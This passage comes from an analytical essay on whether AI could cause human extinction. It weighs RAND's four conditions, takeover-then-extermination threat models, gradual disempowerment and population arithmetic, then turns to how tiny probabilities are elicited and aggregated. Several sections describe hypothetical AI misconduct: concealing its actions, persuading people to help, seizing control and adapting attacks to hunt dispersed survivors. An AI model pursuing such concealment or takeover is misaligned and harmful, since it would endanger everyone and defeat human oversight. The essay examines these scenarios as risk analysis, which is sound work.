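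The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites the study to support the claim in its title. The columnist writes that the researchers acknowledged they couldn't rule out extinction threats but thought they probably should. Vermeer is less reassuring in his own article, where he writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

### Four things an AI would need

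The team listed four conditions, and thought an AI that failed to meet even one of them would fail to cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

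Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to.

The fourth condition offers a lot of protection today. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably shut down before it could hunt for survivors. That protection will weaken if robots become able to maintain these facilities.

The first condition is more doubtful. The RAND researchers concluded that extinction wasn't plausible in any of their three scenarios unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. But in Greenblatt's estimates, the most likely cause of extinction after an AI takeover was industrial growth, which could cause extinction without anyone intending it and isn't covered by any of RAND's scenarios.

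### Why the last people are the hardest to kill

Most disasters kill the people who are easiest to reach. A disease spreads fastest in crowded places with many visitors, and a bomb kills the most people when it hits a city. The survivors therefore tend to be the people hardest to kill in the same way, such as islanders, herders in remote mountains, and anyone with a deep shelter and plenty of stored food. They have also had a warning, so they can close a harbour, move somewhere safer or change what they eat.

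Survivors would also inherit what everyone else left behind. If the world had one month's food in storage when 99% of people died, the remaining 82 million would have enough for more than eight years. Some of it would spoil or be too far away, but they would have time to plant crops.

To see how much killing an extinction-level event requires, imagine a series of independent shocks, each of which kills the same share, d, of the people still alive. After k shocks, the number of survivors is

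8.2 billion × (1 − d)^k

| Share killed by each shock | Survivors after one | Survivors after two | Survivors after three | Shocks needed to get below 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 2.05 billion | 1.03 billion | 21 |
| 90% | 820 million | 82 million | 8.2 million | 7 |
| 99% | 82 million | 820,000 | 8,200 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 8,200 | About 8 | 3 |

A shock that killed 99% of people would be far worse than anything in recorded history. Three in a row, each killing 99% of those still alive, would still leave about 8,200 people, and a fourth would leave about 82.

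### When one shock changes the next

The calculation treats the survivors of each shock as a random sample, which they wouldn't be. Suppose one person in a thousand lives somewhere so remote that each shock kills only half the people there, but 99% of people everywhere else. After three shocks, about a million people would be left in the remote places and about 8,200 in the rest of the world. The total is about 125 times the figure in the table.

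Losing hospitals, fuel and trade would also make survivors more vulnerable to later shocks. Vermeer and colleagues warn that, because of this vulnerability, a population large enough to recover could still die out in the next natural catastrophe. They also expect a capable enemy to combine several methods, so that no single one has to be nearly perfect.

The independence assumption fails most badly if an AI has a reason to pursue the survivors, such as stopping them from building a rival. Unlike a volcano, an AI could adapt its next attack to the people still alive, and it could keep attacking until it succeeded. Living in a remote valley would protect people from the first attack but might do little against the second.

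Even unlimited time would help an AI hunt down the survivors only if it killed people faster than they could replace themselves. If the million remote survivors lived in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the AI found and killed 5% of the groups each year, the population would fall below 5,000 after a little over a century, assuming the remaining groups didn't grow. If those groups grew by 2% a year, it would take nearly 170 years. If the AI found only 2% of the groups a year and the others grew by 3%, the population would rise.

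### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, bases its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), on the argument that an AI would take control first and kill everyone later, if at all. Conquerors seldom need to kill a whole population. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could use any method to kill people, including ordering some to kill others, and could take as long as it liked.

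The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It says the researchers tried to predict the plans of something far cleverer than they are. But if people can't predict what a superintelligence would do, the danger is very hard to assess. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Even Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, says he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", the Los Angeles Times reports.

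One commenter on the Observatory's essay said it unfairly faulted RAND for leaving out loss of control, since RAND had chosen to study methods of killing everyone and had never claimed to study anything broader. Another wanted the essay to name at least one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The first commenter is right about the study's scope, but anyone who cites the study as evidence that AI is unlikely to cause extinction needs it to cover an AI in lasting control as well.

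The example of Rotterdam is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. The German army had already invaded, and most Dutch people expected to survive the occupation. People who learned that surrender meant death would have much less reason to give up. The occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, yet thousands survived in hiding until Germany lost the war. An AI that never lost control would have longer to search for people in hiding.

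In the pathogen scenario that RAND's researchers considered, the AI has to carry out follow-up attacks on isolated groups. The researchers count this as another obstacle, because the AI would have to act after the collapse of the society that kept it running. An AI that already controlled enough robots, factories and power stations wouldn't face that obstacle. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether an AI could ever gain that much control.

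Vermeer's more recent remarks suggest he would answer that nobody can test whether an AI would keep control permanently or whether people could always take it back. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that forecasts of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

The disagreement matters for policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would make a sudden catastrophe less likely or easier to survive, but would do little against an AI that already governed the world. He also supports research on AI safety, which could help in both cases.

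### What past losses show

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. By the table's arithmetic, those deaths amount to at most one of the 21 halvings needed for an extinction-level event.

The Americas lost a larger share. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. This is probably the closest historical case to a series of shocks with an enemy present, because the epidemics came in waves while the colonists were taking land and enslaving survivors. Indigenous Americans number in the tens of millions today, but some peoples did not survive. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, cut off from the coast where they fished, had disappeared as a people by about 1830. They were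 a small population on one island, which is roughly the position of the last survivors in the scenarios above.

Disease alone rarely drives a species extinct. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction.

Humanity may have come closer to extinction in prehistory, but the evidence is disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia 74,000 years ago reduced humanity to a few thousand people, as some researchers used to think. In a 2023 genetic study in *Science*, Hu and colleagues proposed a much older bottleneck, in which our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists doubt that it happened and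 question the study's statistical method.

If Hu and colleagues are right, a population not far from the 5,000 threshold can last a very long time. But the human ancestors they studied already knew how to live off the land, whereas most people today have never had to feed themselves without shops.

### Whether a few thousand people could recover

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance of lasting. A traditional rule of thumb is that a species needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. The total population usually has to be several times larger, because not every individual breeds and some have many more offspring than others. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill et al., 2007) reports a median of about 4,200 individuals across published estimates for 212 species.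 Unlike most of those species, people can store food, treat injuries and plan marriages between villages, so they might survive with fewer.

Some human communities have grown from very small beginnings. Fewer than 30 people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians who came with them, settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790. Most of the men were dead within ten years, many murdered by the others. Yet the population grew by more than 3% a year on average, reaching nearly 200 by 1856.

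Examples of small communities that lasted give too hopeful a picture, because people are more likely to remember them than the ones that disappeared. The Norse settlements in Greenland had perhaps two or three thousand inhabitants at their height, and they vanished in the fifteenth century after more than 400 years. Historians disagree about how many of the last inhabitants died there and how many left.

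The number of survivors also matters less than whether they can reach each other. Four thousand people in one valley could find partners outside their own families and share food after a bad harvest. If the same 4,000 were scattered across the world in 80 groups of 50, each group would be close to the minimum size needed to limit inbreeding. Having many groups would still help the species, because if each had an independent 5% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasted would be 98%. But a volcanic winter or a ruined atmosphere would affect all 80 groups at once, and an AI searching for them could too, so their chances would not be independent.

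In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, with damage to infrastructure and the climate in the two worse cases. She judged it unlikely that the survivors would die out within about a generation in any of them, though she was less confident about the worst. She thought so partly because survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to grow food.

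Her worst case would leave about 820,000 people today, so her conclusion doesn't apply to a few thousand. A population of 4,000 growing by 1% a year would take about 550 years to reach a million. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the rate for most of history before modern medicine, it would take about 5,500 years. The group would have to survive every drought and epidemic in that time, though the earliest ones would be the most dangerous.

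A growing population would also be harder to hide. An AI could easily spot fields, smoke and new villages from above, so people hiding from it might have to stay in small groups and keep moving. That would leave each group more vulnerable to inbreeding, accidents and hunger.

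## Whether a gradual loss of control could shrink the population to a few thousand

People could also lose control of their future without anyone attacking them. Some researchers expect companies and governments to need people less and less as AI improves, until human wishes hardly affect what happens. Whether that would kill nearly everyone, and how soon, is a separate question.

### Losing influence without a takeover

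In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this process gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. A company has to pay its workers and please its customers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fill its army, so it has reasons to keep them fairly content even between elections. If AI does all this work more cheaply, those reasons weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies can ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now.

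Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to invent them and pass them on, but AI systems could increasingly do both. Each loss of control makes the others worse, because companies that no longer need workers can still pay for lobbying, and AI-written media can shape what voters want.

All of this could happen without a misaligned AI. Every system could obey its owner, and every owner could have a sensible reason to replace staff, such as keeping up with competitors who have already done so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough.

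Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route, which she calls "accumulative". In this scenario, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society over the years, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. She calls the usual scenario "decisive", because one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or ruins its prospects.

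Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and hackers can get into household devices. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

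Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps running without people, who might starve while factories keep producing. In Kasirzadeh's example the economy breaks down, so people would at least have less competition for land.

### From lost influence to mass death

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step towards extinction doesn't automatically support the next. The 2025 papers and Kasirzadeh's argue much more carefully for the early steps than for the deaths. Kulveit and his co-authors mostly explain how people would lose influence. They call extinction plausible because the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent, and because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources. But people can survive on far less than they need to flourish.

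Lost income is the most direct link between a gradual loss of control and mass death. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a path from AI that displaces workers to people who can't afford what they need to survive. This is one example scenario, without a probability. Chin's definition of catastrophe also includes events that kill several million people, while a fall to a few thousand survivors would require more than eight billion deaths.

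People could lose access to food even if nobody meant to take it from them. Crops turn well under 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, whereas solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A company with a profitable use for electricity could therefore outbid a farmer for the same field. If that happened everywhere, food prices could rise until anyone who relied on wages or a fixed pension could not afford to eat.

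However, poverty alone is unlikely to reduce the population below 5,000. The world has about 3,000 billionaires, who together with their families would exceed that number. For an extinction-level event, even the richest owners would have to lose their property, or money would have to become useless to them.

Damage to the environment could reach the rich as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes a scenario called the "production web", in which automated companies trade mostly with each other and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and clean water. The scenario shows how the deaths could happen, but it isn't evidence that they would.

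How soon this could happen depends on how fast energy use grows. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the economy gave off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, most of the planet would probably be too hot to live in. Energy use would have to grow 600-fold to reach that level, which takes about 320 years at 2% a year but only 35 years at 20% a year. Pollution could make most of the planet uninhabitable sooner.

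The last link is the dependence that Grey and Segerie describe as "enfeeblement", in which people rely on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. If machines ran the farms, waterworks and power stations for two generations, few people would know how to take over when the machines failed. Such a failure could kill people quickly, but Grey and Segerie consider a permanent collapse extremely unlikely. They cite Luisa Rodriguez, but the leftover supplies she counts on would help much more after a breakdown like the one in 2040 than if a working AI economy still owned them and the land.

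Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it killed well under 1% of the world's population, so it is weak evidence about whether a collapse would leave only a few thousand people.

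### How fast a population can shrink

A slow decline might seem to need no mass deaths at all, because people could simply stop having children. AI might even encourage this, since some people may come to prefer AI companions to human partners. Women need to have about 2.1 children each on average to keep a population steady. If they have f children instead, the population after n generations is roughly

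8.2 billion × (f / 2.1)^n

The table assumes that a generation lasts 30 years and that death rates don't change.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years until fewer than 5,000 people are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, about the European Union's recent average | 67% | 1,060 |
| 1.05 | 50% | 620 |
| 0.75, South Korea's rate in 2024 | 36% | 420 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 220 |

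A population that halves every generation therefore takes about six centuries to complete the 21 halvings. The real decline would start more slowly than the formula suggests, because several generations are alive at once. To leave only a few thousand people, it would also have to include every group. The Amish, a religious community in North America, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. If they kept growing at that rate, they would more than offset the decline elsewhere.

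Now suppose that nobody has another child from today. About two billion people are under 15. If 40% of them live until 2100, roughly the share that today's death rates imply, there would be 800 million people in their seventies and eighties. The population wouldn't fall below the threshold of 5,000 until some time in the 2130s, when the youngest person alive would be well over 100. Sienicki and Sienicki also make the general point that a species that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct.

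An ageing world without young people would struggle to feed and nurse itself unless machines did the work, so many of those 800 million might die early. But that would be a rise in deaths, and a huge rise is what the event requires. To go from 8.2 billion people to 5,000 in T years, the population has to shrink each year by

1 − (5,000 / 8.2 billion)^(1/T)

To fall from 8.2 billion to a few thousand by 2100, the population would have to shrink by about 18% a year for 74 years. About 0.8% of the population now dies each year, so even with no births, the death rate would have to average more than 20 times its present level. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion until 2070, it would then have to shrink by 38% a year, or by 76% a year if it stayed there until 2090.

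Even if the causes built up slowly, the population could fall to a few thousand by 2100 only through mass deaths within short periods. If the decline were steady, with 60% of people dying in every five-year period from now to 2100 and nobody being born, about 8,800 people would be left. Any path that gets below 5,000 by 2100 must therefore include at least one five-year period in which more than 60% of the people alive die.

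### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026) gives the most detailed recent criticism of the slow scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe many feedback loops, but in his reading all of them make matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, blame someone and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers.

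A strike, however, hurts only an employer who needs workers. The weavers lost, and Jedlička partly concedes the point by calling the direct effect of such revolts short-lived. The government sent soldiers against them, and soldiers can at least refuse to shoot. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. If so, protest would work only while people still had something to withhold, such as their labour, and the early stages of losing control may seem too comfortable to protest about. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the system it opposed.

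His argument that countries will differ is more convincing. The European Union has strong labour protections, China's ruling party keeps tight control of its companies, and neither is likely to hand over power in the way the United States might. For disempowerment to become an extinction-level event, every country would have to fail to protect its people. A single country that kept five million people fed would have 1,000 times the threshold of 5,000. But its laws wouldn't protect it from a ruined atmosphere or from a neighbour that used an AI-run army to take its land.

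Voters and owners might also get better warnings than they do now. If AI advisers were honest, voters and owners could ask them where current policies would lead while humans still had the formal power to change course. This depends on alignment working well, which is possible in the gradual scenario, and on people being willing to accept the disadvantages of changing course even if their competitors didn't.

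Owning property may protect people even if they have no work. In a discussion thread titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant argues that people could live on savings, investments and welfare payments, with the law protecting their property from AI systems far more capable than they are. If a bare living costs $1,000 a year, supporting all 8.2 billion people would take $8.2 trillion a year, only about 7% of what the world produces today. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the cost of living stayed the same, it would take less than 1%.

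Another participant in the same thread asks what legal ownership would mean once people had no power to enforce it. Courts depend on police, and by then the police might be machines controlled by someone else. Governments have often seized the property of groups that couldn't defend themselves. But companies and AI systems may have their own reasons to keep property rights secure, since a law that let them take from people might make their own holdings less safe. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to protect owners who contribute nothing.

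### What a deadline of 2100 leaves out

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence by 2100. She thinks the population would eventually fall below 5,000 in a fifth of those futures, but would do so by 2100 in only a tenth of that fifth. Leaving aside AI that kills people deliberately after taking control, she should put the chance of an extinction-level event at 0.6% by 2100 and 6% with no deadline. Her chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 could be as high as 30%, because the broader definitions count a permanent loss of influence as soon as it happens.

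This is one reason a forecast for the next thousand years can be much higher than one for this century. Someone who worries mainly about gradual disempowerment could agree with the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for 2100 and still think humanity's long-run prospects are poor.

Forecasts of smaller disasters also set an upper limit on the probability of a slow decline to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, because any such decline would include a global catastrophe. The median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. But the panel's question covered only catastrophes "directly" caused by AI, and some experts may not have counted a famine that followed decades of lost wages and rising land prices.

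## How very small probabilities are elicited and combined

The LEAP experts may have read the word "directly" in different ways. The form of the question can affect estimates of very small probabilities far more than such differences in interpretation. In one experiment, members of the public lowered their estimate of extinction by AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed how they asked.

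### Getting a number out of someone

Most surveys ask only for a percentage. The instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explain that 0% means an event will certainly not happen, 50% means it is as likely as not, and anything below 50% means it probably won't happen. They don't explain how to choose between 5% and 0.0005%.

Estimates given only in words can be worse than numerical ones. In 1961 the American general David Gray judged that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. He meant about 30%, but officials took this as encouragement. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray later thought his vague language had contributed to the blunder. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, cites a four-year forecasting experiment as evidence that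 experts convey more useful information when they have to give a number.

A researcher can also help someone narrow down an estimate by giving them a known probability for comparison. In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings probably killed more people than lightning, so she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Her estimate rose at least 14-fold, which shows that examples of rare events don't always push people towards lower numbers.

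Karger says nobody yet knows whether such examples help on average. He and Pavel Atanasov are testing different ways of asking people for probabilities, using questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggest that some ways produce more accurate answers than others. But a method that works for estimating the risk of death by lightning, which has killed people every year, may not work for an event that has never happened.

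### What goes wrong near zero

People tend to round their probability estimates. Grey and Segerie list estimates from eleven well-known people, and only Paul Christiano's 46% doesn't look rounded. Rounding 46% to 50% changes little, but someone who thinks the probability is 0.01% and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which means the event is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times their actual estimate.

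Some people write 5% when they only mean "unlikely". Suppose 1,000 people all believe that the chance of something is 1 in 10,000, but 100 of them write 5%. The mean answer is then 0.51%, about 50 times what anyone believes. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can answer less than 0%.

Offering ranges doesn't solve the problem if the lowest range is wide. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the lowest of the seven options was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", and the researchers counted it as 2.5%. If an attendee thought the chance was one in a million, they would have recorded an estimate 25,000 times too high. This mattered little for an audience whose median was around 50%, but the same options would put most superforecasters in the same range. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for medical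 specialists that places words near the numbers. Its designers added "(almost)" to the most extreme expressions to leave room for very small and very large probabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether to express probabilities as percentages or frequencies. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, may be more useful below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in x", because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 since 700 is the bigger number. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites an experiment in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research.

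People's estimates for different deadlines may also be hard to reconcile. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear war was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Taken literally, these medians place half of the risk up to 2100 before 2030 and none of it between 2030 and 2050. More likely, many people chose the smallest number that felt natural and paid little attention to the date. Researchers can prevent outright contradictions by first asking for the chance of a global catastrophe, then asking what share of such catastrophes would end in extinction, and multiplying the two.

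### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

For its public survey, the Institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered the same questions about extinction as the tournament's participants. The Institute later gave the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked for odds instead of percentages.

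| Median public estimate, by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |

AI's share of the total hardly changed, rising from two-fifths to a half. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea how large any of them is.

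The lower figures aren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, the Institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case 1 in 30 million reflects the range of the list more than their view of AI. Showing people a list of tiny probabilities after they had already answered may also have hinted that their first answers were too high.

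The experiment changed both the response format, from percentages to odds, and the examples shown, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One thought it was the format, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed testing this by giving one group percentages with examples of very rare events, and another group odds with examples of common events such as rolling a five on a die.

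It matters more whether the experts' and superforecasters' estimates would also have changed, but in September 2024 Karger said the Institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on either group. Both groups had seen earlier estimates in the tournament's background material, which could have anchored them at a few per cent. An employee of the Institute, giving a personal opinion, expected a smaller effect, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of asking about low probabilities among the Institute's ideas for future research.

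### How wording changed AI researchers' answers

AI researchers' estimates also depend on wording. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their 2023 extinction question to random groups of respondents. The median was 5% when they asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% when they asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome.

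A disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader category. The narrower disaster could get the higher estimate without any individual contradicting themselves, because different people answered each question. But since they were assigned to the groups at random, the wording is the most likely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

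Questions about dates produced larger gaps. Half the respondents estimated the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by given years, and their combined answers reached 50% in 34 years. The other half estimated the year when that chance would reach given levels, and their combined answers reached 50% in only 17 years. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. When they asked about all "occupations" instead of all "tasks", the date for a 50% chance was 2116 instead of 2047, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement.

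In Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich complained that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focused on how much to worry. He doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and noted that nobody had asked them for reasons. Tim van Erven regretted the lack of a mechanism and objected that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when.

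Katja Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is more a reason to ask about the subject than a defence of the question's wording. A better defence of the wording is that her team tested several versions and published the differences. Van Erven's complaint that the question named no mechanism may also weaken the conclusion he would prefer, since the version that came closest to naming one had the higher median.

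### Three ways to combine five forecasts

If five forecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their median estimate is 1% and their mean is 12.2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. Convert each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p). Multiply the n odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result, G, back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

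combined probability = G/(1 + G)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds:

| Forecast | Odds | Logarithm of the odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −4.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 0.1111 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The logarithms average −1.99, which corresponds to odds of 0.0102 and a probability of about 1%. It matches the median only because these forecasts happen to be spread fairly evenly on either side of 1% on a logarithmic scale. Changing one forecast at a time shows how differently the rules behave:

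| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Highest forecast rises from 50% to 99% | 1% | 22.0% | 2.5% |
| Middle forecast rises from 1% to 5% | 5% | 13.0% | 1.4% |
| Lowest forecast falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.1% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five forecasters has the right probability but has no idea which. That person gives each forecaster a one-in-five chance of being right, so their overall probability is the average of the five. The mean also keeps related answers consistent, because if each forecaster's figures for separate causes of extinction add up to their total, the mean figures will add up to the mean total.

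The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks every forecaster is trying to measure the same thing and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Its defenders also like that forecasts can be updated on new evidence before or after they are combined, with the same result. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, so each multiplies their odds by ten. The geometric mean then gives 9.3% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 58% if the combined figure of 12.2% is updated directly, but 31% if the five forecasts are updated first and then averaged.

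The geometric mean's weakness is its sensitivity to very small estimates. If one of five forecasts changes from 0.01% to one in a billion, the mean falls by a factor of ten, yet the public experiment suggests that many people can't tell such numbers apart.

The tournament's organisers reported medians. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This makes it a good choice if the extreme answers may be typing errors, jokes, or 5% used to mean "unlikely". But an extreme answer from the only person who understood the problem would have just as little effect on it.

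Some researchers then push the combined forecast further from 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and tends to be too cautious. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns 1% into about 0.01%. This usually improves accuracy on short-range questions, but it makes the forecast worse when the combined forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. For extinction, researchers have no track record from which to judge whether to adjust the forecast or by how much.

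### Why the mean and the median are so far apart

In the example, the two highest forecasts account for 12 of the mean's 12.2 percentage points. In surveys, too, high answers from a minority of respondents often account for most of the mean. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. If four-fifths of the researchers averaged 4%, the other fifth would have to average 65%, and their answers would account for about 80% of the mean.

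The tournament's forecasts varied even more. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. For 2100, most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* combines both groups' forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, and estimates the risk of extinction from AI at about 0.0055% a year, or roughly 0.4% by 2100. The arithmetic mean is probably much higher, because a few high answers can raise it a lot. If one forecaster in twenty gave 37%, those answers alone would add about 1.9 percentage points to it.

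The same analysis excludes forecasts of exactly zero, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were. But people who answered zero probably meant that the risk was extremely small, so leaving them out raises the result. Suppose 153 forecasts have a geometric mean of 0.4% and seven more are zero. Counting each zero as one in a million lowers the combined figure to 0.28%, and counting it as one in a quadrillion lowers it to 0.11%. The median would barely change in either case.

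### What one summary figure hides

Suppose a government should pay for a precaution only if the risk of extinction is above 5%. It will refuse if its advisers report the median of the five forecasts, 1%, but pay if they report the mean, 12.2%. An official who saw all five forecasts would realise that the decision depends mostly on whether to believe the forecaster who said 50%, and could ask that person why. If the official then gave that forecaster a 1 in 50 chance of being right and divided the remaining probability equally among the other four, the weighted mean would be 3.7%, and the government would refuse.

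A single figure also doesn't show whether more research would be useful. Ten advisers who all say 10% have the same mean as nine who say 0% and one who says 100%, but in the second case, finding out who is right could change the decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from the LEAP panel. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

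Confidence intervals can also mislead. For the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. One commenter on the Institute's announcement explained that the interval measures how precisely the survey estimated this median, and that it is probably narrow partly because so many people gave the same round numbers. It doesn't measure how much superforecasters disagree or how close any of them is to the truth. Another commenter took it as a sign of surprisingly little uncertainty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it includes a number, even if the number is only a guess. A narrow interval around the number could increase that trust further.

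## Whether forecasting skill extends to a century

People normally judge whose forecasts to trust by comparing them with what happened. No one can do this yet for forecasts of human extinction by 2100, and if extinction happened, there would be no survivors to make the comparison.

### How forecasts are normally checked

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, especially when the probabilities are low. The superforecasters gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance. If they are well calibrated, about one in 263 of the events they give that chance will happen.

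Good calibration also isn't enough. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score,

(f − x)²

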